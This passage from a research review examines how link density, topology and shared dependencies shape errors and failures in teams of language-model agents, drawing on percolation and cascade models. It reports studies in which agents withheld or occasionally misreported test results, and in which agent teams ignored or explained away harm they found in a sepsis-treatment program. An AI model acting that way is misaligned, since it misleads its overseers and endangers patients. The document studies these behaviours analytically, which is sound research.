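A solution with T parts takes T − 1 such steps. Multiplying the growth factors of all the steps and setting the product to 1 gives the degree at which the team ends with as many wrong candidates as it started with:

d_c = −(T − 1)·ln b / Σ ln(1 − mq_t).

In this puzzle, the same part can occur in many candidates. A candidate with t parts has a t/16 chance of containing the part that another agent tested, so q_t is about t/16. No results have arrived by the first step, so they eliminate candidates only at the second and third, when candidates have two and three parts. With b = 2 and m = 1,

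d_c = −3 ln 2 / [ln(14/16) + ln(13/16)] ≈ 6.1.

The table shows what the same calculation gives for other degrees.

| Agents each agent hears from | Wrong candidates after three steps, per 100 at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 800 |
| 4 | 204 |
| 6 | 103 |
| 8 | 52 |
| 16 | 3 |

A team just past the critical degree is still unlikely to succeed. Suppose it starts with the right candidate and 20 wrong ones, and finally picks at random from those that remain. Its chance of success is 5% at the critical degree, 9% with eight links per agent and 60% with 16. This rise is smooth, but it gets steeper when the solution has more parts, because the growth factor compounds over more steps. Zheng and colleagues saw this steepening in runs with 80 agents and solutions of three to eight parts, although they had only eight runs for each degree. The transition was smooth for every number of parts they tried.

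The number of links needed also depends on the structure of the problem. When parts recur, d_c is roughly 2L·ln b/(mT), where L is the number of possible parts. Doubling the length of the solution then halves the number of links needed, because a longer candidate contains more parts that a result could refute. When agents instead narrow a search step by step, for example from a faulty program to a faulty module to a faulty line, the number of links needed grows in proportion to the depth of the search. This is because a result helps only the agents searching the same branch, and the agents spread over more branches as the search goes deeper. The number of links needed can then exceed the number of agents available.

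Some problems have no such balance. A wrong guess at a password reveals nothing about other guesses, so sharing it only stops other agents from repeating it. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, extra links cannot shorten the sequence.

### Language-model agents often need more links

Zheng and colleagues tested the prediction with teams of 40 agents on three problems whose parts recur. One was the puzzle. In another, agents looked for the six settings, out of 46 possible, that together make an aircraft collision-avoidance program fail. In the third, a physics task, they had to identify which four of 16 possible terms make up an equation of motion. Each agent heard from 0, 8, 16, 24 or all 39 of the others.

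Agents that followed fixed rules came close to the predictions on all three problems. On the physics task, they needed on average 17% more links than predicted.

The language-model agents chose what to test and which candidates to drop. In some runs, the software sent all of an agent's test results to its neighbours. In others, the agents decided which neighbours to message and what to tell them. The table gives the estimated critical degrees for agents that the researchers told to aim for the best team result.

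| Agents | Puzzle, automatic | Puzzle, free | Aircraft, automatic | Aircraft, free | Physics, automatic | Physics, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6.1 | – | 10.9 | – | 6.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 8.3 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 10.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

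These values are less exact than they look. No team had between one and seven links per agent, so a figure such as 6.6 comes from drawing a straight line between the results for 0 and 8. The experiment shows roughly how many links it takes for a team's behaviour to shift, but not how abrupt the shift is.

Agents needed more links when they communicated freely, mainly because they withheld results. The prompt allowed them to lie, but they misreported at most 1.2% of outcomes and left out far more. The larger Qwen model passed on only 36% of its negative results and the smaller one 52%, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4 nano and 84% for GPT-6 Luna. According to the formula, reporting half as many results should roughly double the number of links needed. This fits the smaller Qwen model on the puzzle, where the critical degree rose from 6.6 to 12.8, but the same correction overestimates the increase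 for the Qwen models on the other two problems. Telling agents to aim for their own success rather than the team's made little difference.

Teams needed extra links even when sharing was automatic, which withholding cannot explain. The formula assumes agents choose their tests at random and independently, but the language models tended to build on parts the team had already confirmed, which left earlier wrong parts untested. They also often repeated one another's tests.

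More reasoning made this crowding worse. Increasing GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort usually raised the critical degree and otherwise hardly changed it. Between the lowest and highest settings, the average number of different parts that agents tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 on the aircraft problem and from 14.2 to 8.8 on the physics task. Yet individual agents were at least as likely to complete the search with more reasoning. A higher critical degree therefore means that each link eliminates fewer wrong candidates, rather than that the team is weaker. Many messages repeat what the receiver already knows. Giving agents different parts to test might help such a team more than adding links.

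### Intermediate density and central coordination

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tracked how correct and wrong outputs spread through teams with different numbers of links. Moderately sparse networks usually performed best because they limited the spread of errors while still letting useful information through. This matches the conflict between reliability and error spread described earlier. The results show no sign of a sudden change on either side of this optimum.

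*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The study used nine models and six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Every design had the same tools and total amount of computation, so each agent in a team had less computation than the single agent.

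| Design | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | No one; a last step joins the answers | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | Coordinator with workers, and some workers with each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | Coordinator with each worker | 4.4 | 46.3% |

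Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures from the text that agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The figures do not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. The average success rates imply that independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams about equally often. Nor can the figure of 17.2 measure errors passing from agent to agent, since the agents in independent teams exchanged no messages. The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 is better evidence for checking answers before combining them than for any particular number of links. After the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination, error amplification by itself no longer had a significant effect on performance.

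The best design depended strongly on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised average success from 35% to 63%. Separate agents could study the news, company filings and the effects on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On the Minecraft tasks, success fell from 57% for a single agent to 28% for centralised teams and 17% for independent ones. Making a wall takes three steps in a fixed order, and the teams used much of their budget discussing steps that one agent could carry out alone.

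A single agent's success rate was the most reliable guide to whether a team would help. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. In the fitted formula, the benefit of a team shrinks steadily as single agents improve and reaches zero at about that point. The 45% rule was right for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. The published version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes it as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models solve more tasks alone, so the rule would now favour single agents more often on tasks like these.

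### A second route for the evidence

One extra route for a message can matter more than the total number of links. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs of agent teams. The runs covered 100 tasks, three model configurations and three topologies (a sequence of agents, a hierarchy and a flat team). With these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequences and 3.2% for hierarchies.

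Almost all of the difference between the topologies came from one stage of the work, when evidence is sent to the agent that checks or decides. When the researchers disturbed instructions to agents or results from tools, the three topologies differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. When they removed the message carrying the evidence, flat teams did about 66.5 points better than the others. On administrative tasks, flat teams succeeded in at least 94% of runs without that message, and the other two topologies never succeeded. Flat teams did better because the evidence could still reach the agent by a second path.

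Zhou and colleagues did not add routes one at a time, so the large difference between their three designs does not show a tipping point. For a single message, though, the effect is close to all or nothing. If the message is lost on its only route, the deciding agent never receives the evidence, but a second route may still deliver it. The second route has to be separate from the first, because attempts to recover evidence failed when the same fault affected every path.

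Operators may not notice the loss. Among failed runs with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of a problem. The share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. The receiving agent could read such a message normally and carry on.

Topology also seems to affect what kind of mistake a team makes. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a strong association between topology and type of mistake in 851 records of agent teams. Chains more often lost or ignored information, and teams with a central coordinator had more trouble with verification. Agents that all read one shared conversation more often departed from the instructions or contradicted themselves. Different topologies often came from different software, which could explain part of the association, but the researchers saw similar patterns in 408 runs that used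 the same software throughout. These findings concern types of mistake and don't identify a threshold number of links.

### When discussion grows faster than agents can combine it

Larger teams also have to combine their members' work. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, recorded 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents. They followed each starting claim through all the work it led to, including subtasks, revisions, objections and attempts to merge several claims into one, and they call this chain a coordination cascade.

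Most cascades were small, but a few were very large. Over a wide range of sizes they followed a power law: the number of cascades of size x fell roughly as x^−α, with α mostly between 2 and 3. Beyond a certain size, limits such as context length made cascades rarer than the power law alone would imply. The largest cascade grew with team size N as about N^0.85, while the largest number of claims combined in one merge grew only as about N^0.42. At those rates, going from 8 to 512 agents would make the largest cascade about 34 times larger and the largest merge less than six times larger.

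Success was highest at moderate levels of coordination, and 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed. Failed runs had more objections and fewer merges than successful ones. Difficult tasks might cause both long discussions and failure, so this comparison does not show that discussion caused the failures. Venkatesh and Cui provide better evidence with an intervention that triggers a merge whenever a cascade gets too far ahead of its merges. The intervention improved success, especially where the imbalance was greatest.

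Heavy-tailed sizes can arise in a system close to a threshold, where each event leads to about one more on average, or when agents prefer to work on claims that have already received attention. Venkatesh and Cui found such a preference. They did not vary any quantity through a tipping point, and success declined over a range of intensities, so their results fit a gradual loss of coordination better than a sudden shift.

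Their comparison of topologies calls for caution. They report that denser networks have more large cascades, which corresponds to a lower α. The reported α is exactly 0.30 lower on a mesh than on a chain in all 16 combinations of task and event type. Separate fits to noisy data would be very unlikely to give the same difference every time.

### When every agent leaves safety to another

A team can have enough links to share a problem and still not solve it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders who had no links to one another. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to get at least 95% of cases treated, at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.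 No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams usually chose less safety than a single agent running the same model. The researchers then tried several changes to the team. One was a group chat where all nine agents could talk to one another. Another was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to edit anyone's work. A third was a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, setting out what the whole system had to achieve. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the original team, in percentage points.

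| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 |

The group chat is the closest test here of extra links, although the manager also had instructions to coordinate through it. It nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview but did not narrow it for Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Combining a safety lead with a document helped most reliably.

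Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and assumes another agent will deal with problems in the whole. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often. When they discovered harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank by 84%. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

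Teams also did worse than single agents on a second program, which recommended news articles and had to balance popularity against misinformation. Here the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at three points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about results on another. The researchers did not vary the number of agents or links step by step, so the study shows differences between ways of organising a team but cannot show a sudden shift.

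### Does topology matter more than the model?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the pattern of interaction determines how safe a team is, and that the model only changes how strong the effect is. They gave 5,760 invented credit applications to four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate. In one arrangement, the agents spoke in turn and the last one decided. In another, the agents judged each application independently and a separate agent combined their answers.

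Speaking order strongly affected approval rates. For a small model, they ranged from 67% to over 95% across the 24 possible orders, and were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The strongest part of the argument is that testing each agent alone would not reveal this effect.

The rest of the evidence also suggests that the results depend on the model. Bajaj and colleagues say that larger models make order effects stronger, but the approval rates of a model with 70 billion parameters varied by only 14 points. Another analysis in the same paper gives wider ranges, 59 points for small models and 21 or more for large ones, but the larger models again varied less. The researchers also found that large models agreed with one another over 99.9% of the time, which they attribute to each agent following the one before, but copies of one model reading the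 same application might agree anyway.

The arrangement with separate judgements is the clearest counterexample. With a model of 3 billion parameters, it approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, so it hardly distinguished between good and bad risks. With the 70-billion-parameter model, approvals rose from 75% for low scores to 90% for high ones. The topology was the same in both cases, but the system was useful only with the larger model. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the failure to the small model's limited ability.

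Other studies disagree about which matters more:

- Zhou and colleagues found that switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of the runs that had failed because of a communication fault, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.
- In the sepsis task of Srinivasan and colleagues, the model explained 5% of the variation in safety and the team's organisation another 16%. For the news recommender, the figures were 24% and 6%.
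- Kim and colleagues could predict 36.0% of the variation in performance from the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents. Adding their measures of coordination raised this only to 36.3%.

These figures are not directly comparable, because each depends on how widely the researchers varied the models and the teams. In a study of three similar models, the choice of model will seem to matter little, and adding one very weak model could reverse the result. "Organisation" in the sepsis task also includes written instructions and assigned responsibilities, which are not links. The gain that Kim and colleagues found is small partly because it is an average across tasks. The same design greatly improved results in financial analysis and greatly worsened them in Minecraft.

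No single number of links suits every team, because the effect of extra links depends on the model. In the group chat results, the same extra links raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 54 percentage points with one model and lowered it by three with another. An operator who replaces the model in a tested team may therefore need a different topology, and has to test the new model and topology together.

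## When one failure adds load or loss to others

Errors and conventions spread because agents accept what others tell them, but failures can spread without persuasion. If one agent stops working, others may inherit its tasks, lose money it owed them, or wait for a service that never arrives. Filters that catch false claims don't prevent this, because every message may be correct.

### Overloaded agents

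*TANGCO* (2026) models overload by giving each node a load and a capacity. If the load exceeds the capacity, the node fails and splits its load equally among its working neighbours, which may then fail too.

In an invented example, ten agents each handle 80 tasks an hour and can handle at most 100. If they are linked in a ring, a failed agent's two neighbours split its tasks. Each then has 120, so both fail, and the failures continue until no agent is left. If every agent is linked to every other, the remaining nine share the failed agent's tasks and have about 89 each. A second failure brings the remaining eight to exactly 100, which they can still handle. A third leaves seven agents with about 114 each, so they all fail.

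If m agents in the fully linked group fail, they release 80m tasks, and the survivors have room for 20 more each. The group therefore survives as long as

80m ≤ 20(10 − m),

which is true for up to two failures. A third raises the total loss from two agents to ten. The same calculation applies whenever a scheduler spreads work evenly over all survivors, which is the main rule in *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (2026).

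Refusing some of the work can prevent this collapse. Seven agents can handle 700 of the 800 tasks, so they would all keep working if the scheduler dropped 100. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (2026) derives the minimum load that a network must leave unserved after several nodes fail together. It also accounts for unequal spare capacity. If one neighbour has room for 10 more tasks and another for 70, they can take on 80 between them, but splitting those 80 equally would overload the first.

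### When traffic takes another route

A failure can also overload distant nodes by changing the routes that messages take. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models this. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load L is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity is fixed at (1 + α)L, so α = 0.2 means 20% spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic moves to the new shortest paths, and any node now above its capacity fails too.

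The table shows the effect of removing a single node with one of the highest loads. "Lost" nodes are those outside the largest connected component at the end.

| Network | Nodes | Spare capacity | Nodes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, mean degree 2.0 | About 5,000 | 20% | Over 60% |
| Heavy-tailed, mean degree 2.0 | About 5,000 | 100% | Over 20% |
| Heavy-tailed, mean degree 3.1 | 5,000 | 5% | Over 90% |
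| Exactly three links per node | 5,000 | 5% | Almost none |
| Map of the Internet | 6,474 | 40% | Over 20% |
| Power grid of the western United States | 4,941 | 100% | Over half |

Removing a random node rarely caused much damage, because most nodes carry little traffic. Without overload, the similar Internet map mentioned earlier broke up only after losing the best-connected 3% of its nodes.

A node's load can matter more than its number of links. In the power grid, where nodes have fairly similar numbers of links, removing heavily loaded nodes started large cascades, but removing the best-connected ones did not. An operator looking for critical agents should therefore measure how much work passes through each agent as well as count its links.

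These cascades eventually stop because the network breaks into small pieces. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) finds that nodes in small clusters have low loads and avoid overload, but they no longer carry traffic across the network.

### Two networks that need each other

Some nodes fail because they lose something they need, even though their own load has not changed. For example, power stations need a communication network for control, and the communication network needs electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

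Suppose some nodes in network A fail. Their partners in network B then fail, which cuts other nodes off from B's giant component. Those nodes' partners in A fail next, and the failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, c the mean degree of both networks, and S the share still working at the end. The chance that a node has a link to the working component of one network is 1 − exp(−cS), as in the calculation for a single random network. A node now needs such a link in both networks, so

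S = p[1 − exp(−cS)]².

For a single network, the bracket is not squared, and the giant component shrinks smoothly to zero as p falls. With the square, the right-hand side is about pc²S² for small S, which is less than S when S is close enough to zero, so a very small working component cannot sustain itself. The smallest component that can sustain itself contains a fraction 1.256/c of the nodes, and it disappears when p falls below 2.455/c.

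The table shows the results for a mean degree of 4, as a share of the original nodes.

| Nodes lost at random | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Just past the tipping point, the collapse can seem to be slowing. In the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, if 40% of nodes fail at first, 53% still work after the first stage, 43% after the second and 39% after the third. From the sixth stage to the tenth, each stage removes only about 1.5 percentage points. The losses then speed up, and no working nodes are left after the fifteenth. An operator who saw the losses shrinking might wrongly conclude that the system was recovering.

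Dependence between networks also reverses the advantage of hubs. A single heavy-tailed network is very resistant to random losses, but when two networks depend on each other, a more uneven distribution of links makes collapse more likely for the same mean degree. This is because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and a more uneven network has more nodes with few links, which are easily cut off.

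### Weaker dependence

In practice, only some of a network's nodes may depend on another network. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) found that reducing the share of dependent nodes can make the transition continuous. Suppose both networks are random with a mean degree of 4, and every node in B depends on a node in A. B then collapses abruptly only if more than about 21% of A's nodes also depend on B. At that share, B's giant component shrinks smoothly and disappears once A has lost about 54% of its nodes. Below it, failures still pass back and forth between the networks, but a few extra initial failures no longer destroy a large working component.

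This result depends on how the links are arranged. In *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012), two square grids collapse abruptly if any fixed share of their nodes, however small, depend on each other. A single grid keeps its giant component until about 41% of its nodes have failed, while two fully dependent grids collapse after about 17%. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) describes an intermediate case, in which the giant component of a heavy-tailed network first drops sharply and then shrinks smoothly to zero.

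None of these models was built for AI agents, and nobody seems to have measured what share of deployed agents are mutually dependent. Without that figure, we cannot use the models to predict whether a failure in a real agent system would cause gradual or sudden damage.

### Banks that share losses

Links between banks can both absorb and spread losses. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) simulates 1,000 banks, each with 20% of its assets in loans to other banks, divided equally among its borrowers. Each bank can absorb losses of up to 4% of its assets. If one borrower defaults, a bank with four borrowers loses 5% and fails, while a bank with six loses 3.3% and survives unless a second borrower defaults. This resembles Watts's threshold rule and also produces a cascade window.

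When banks had a mean of three to four borrowers each, the failure of one random bank spread to more than 5% of the system in about 80% of simulations. When the mean was above eight, failure spread that far in at most 5 of 1,000 simulations, but every bank failed in those cases. The average damage from such cascades was therefore low, at no more than about five banks per initial failure. Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile".

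A good safety record can therefore be misleading. The financial system withstood fairly large shocks before 2007, but *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010), the later version of the paper, argues that this was not a reliable guide to its future robustness. A general downturn can also make a previously safe network vulnerable to the failure of one bank, because it reduces banks' capital and so widens the cascade window.

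Extra links help only if banks divide the same lending among more borrowers. If total lending grew faster than the number of links, extra links would always increase the risk of contagion. The fixed message budget described earlier leads to a similar distinction for errors. Losses can also spread between banks that have not lent to each other, because when failed banks sell assets, prices fall and every bank holding similar assets loses capital.

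Economists have derived an exact condition for when dense links stop protecting banks in a related model. Each of n banks normally earns a, owes v to outside creditors such as employees, and has debts to other banks. One bank loses an amount ε. Outside creditors are first in line, so the bank's shortfall of ε − (a − v) falls on the banks it owes. On a complete network, the other n − 1 banks share this shortfall equally, and each can absorb a − v. No other bank defaults if

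ε < n(a − v),

that is, if the loss is smaller than the spare money of all banks together. Above this limit, all banks on the complete network default. The result assumes that debts between banks are large enough to pass the losses on.

Suppose ten banks each earn 30 and owe 28 to outside creditors, so the limit is 20. The table shows how many default after one bank suffers a loss.

| Loss | Ring | Complete network | Two separate complete groups of five |
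|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Dense links protect best against the smaller loss, but when the loss is larger, dividing the banks into separate groups saves half of them. However, the first group's outside creditors then lose 15, compared with 5 on the complete network.

Overloaded agents show the same trade-off. If the ten agents in the first example were split into two groups of five that did not transfer tasks to each other, two failures could bring down five agents instead of two, but three failures could bring down at most six instead of all ten. The better design depends on how many agents are likely to fail at once.

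### Shared services as hidden hubs

Many agents can fail at once if they share a model, a tool or an orchestrator (software that assigns their work). The shared service acts as a hub, even if it does not appear on a map of messages between agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw at one provider could quickly reach every application built on its models. This risk is partly reduced because each provider has several model families with different weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar dependence on a few cloud companies.

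This dependence can greatly increase the risk of an overload cascade. The fully linked group of ten agents collapses if three fail. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given hour, three or more fail together in about 0.011% of hours. If all ten instead depend on one service that is down in 1% of hours, they all stop whenever it is down. The group is then about 90 times as likely to collapse, even though each agent is as reliable as before.

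*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same argument about faults in a shared model. Faults in separate models tend to average out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a shared model does not. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it shows how the risk arises but not how large it is.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

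Using different models helps only if their mistakes differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice results from two leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

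Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others and an accurate model's remaining "errors" are more likely to come from mistakes in the answer key. But the study also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, yet an operator who chose them for variety would have gained almost none.

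*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. A comparison with independent human forecasters would show how much of the correlation is specific to the models.

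Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why correlation limits the benefit of adding agents. If each of N agents has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents averages out the variation specific to each agent but not the variation they share. In one experiment, researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of their trades that did not respond to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not bring it below 0.010. Even a very large group would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as two independent models would.

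The correlation was higher between more capable models. This evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider, but they could easily have missed one with such a small sample.

They also simulated markets in which language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. When the models saw an accurate estimate of the asset's value, prices moved closer to that value as the models' share of the market grew. In another test, every model read commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error then rose steeply with the models' share and reached five to seven times the baseline when all traders were models. The agents did not exchange messages, so blocking links between them would not have helped.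 Because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, the result shows how the models respond to coordinated false information, not how often they would make such mistakes on their own.

### What outages show

The best direct evidence of shared dependence comes from service outages. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers and compared outages with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs was 33% lower than expected. It was 34% lower two days later and rebounded on the third day. The same accounts' releases of programs unrelated to trading did not change, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

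An outage at a language model provider slowed many separate developers at once, but the trading programs they had already released continued as normal. These programs act within milliseconds, while a call to a language model can take several seconds, so they don't rely on one during a trade. Agents that call a model at every step would be more exposed to an outage, unless they could switch to another provider.

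Agents switching to another provider could overload it. If three providers each handled a third of all requests, losing one would add 50% to the load on the other two. This would not have to cause a cascade, because a provider can stay online by rejecting requests that exceed its capacity, though some agents would then stop working.

No one seems to have published a measurement of an overload cascade among AI agents or from one model provider to another. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classifies 156 serious incidents as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, inference software or operations, but has no separate category for overload caused by another service's failure. Researchers could use Wu's registry for a first test of whether an outage at one provider makes outages at others more likely in the following hours. They would also need data on where requests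 went, because two providers that use the same cloud company could fail together without either overloading the other.

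## Are deployed agent populations near a threshold?

Agent populations can shift suddenly, but that does not mean deployed ones are about to. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give reasons to think real deployments are exposed. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. Networks of agents are becoming larger, faster and denser.
2. Their links change easily, for instance when one software update connects or disconnects many agents.
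3. Agents respond to one another, so a change in one can feed back through the rest.
4. Some of these networks lie near a tipping point.
5. Operators would not see a shift coming.

Hammond and colleagues warn that sudden shifts can happen, but they don't say that any existing network is close to one. They acknowledged in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and often tightly controlled. The premise that deployed populations are near a tipping point is therefore the one that most needs evidence.

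### How large are real deployments?

Companies deploy few agents on average, but the number is growing. In a survey of 1,050 IT leaders at large organisations in late 2025, Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) found an average of 12 agents per organisation, which respondents expected to rise to about 20 within two years. Half of the agents worked in isolation. Salesforce sells software for connecting agents, so it has an interest in presenting isolation as a problem.

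More companies are now connecting their agents. KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of large US companies in April and May 2026 for *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). The share of companies coordinating several agents across workflows had doubled in one quarter, from 9% to 18%, while the share using any agents stayed at just over half.

A group of 12 agents is too small for a sharp transition, which is a good objection to applying percolation theory to a single company. But an error can still reach every member of such a group, as it did in most of the small teams that Xie and colleagues tested. Small groups can also become connected through links between companies. As with the agent teams described earlier, about one random link for every two companies would be enough for a giant component to form.

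Public registries suggest much larger populations, but most of their entries are not working agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities in August 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file with an address where other software could reach the agent. That leaves roughly 12,000 agents. On Ethereum, nearly half the registrations came from bulk transactions.

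Payments are better evidence of activity. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments in 30 days through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. The payments averaged about five cents and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. Some of the buyers may be ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

These totals do not show whether the buyers and sellers form one network. Every seller had at least one buyer, so if no account both bought and sold, the mean degree was at least 1.7. In a random network, that would be enough for a giant component. But if each seller had only one buyer, the network would consist of 16,892 separate stars, each centred on one buyer. Since the payments are public, researchers could settle the question by listing who paid whom.

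*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) measures this more directly. Calin created the Pilot Protocol, a network on which two agents must agree to trust each other before exchanging messages. In February 2026, Calin mapped its 626 agents. They had an average of five links each, and the best-connected agent had 39. The largest connected component contained 66% of the agents.

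The network is well past the percolation threshold, although Calin suggests that this share places it near the threshold. The published counts of connected triples imply that an agent reached along a link has about eight other links on average. Around three of these lead back to contacts of the agent where the path started, which leaves about five that lead further. A giant component needs an average of only slightly more than one such link, so adding or removing a few random links would change little. A third of the agents are outside the largest component because they have no contacts or belong to small separate groups.

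Faster messaging raises the error reproduction factor only if correction doesn't speed up as much. If agents send messages ten times as fast, the factor stays the same when they also correct themselves ten times as fast, but it becomes ten times as large when they still wait for a person to notice mistakes.

### Can one update change the links?

Many agents depend on the same infrastructure, so one event can remove many links. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) tested 179 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Of the 76 that responded, 65 were on Cloudflare's network.

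The share of servers on Cloudflare's network depends heavily on the sample. One directory supplied 56 of the 76 servers, all on the same web domain. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, only 9 of the other 20 are. A Cloudflare outage would remove links, so it could stop agents from working but would not by itself help an error spread.

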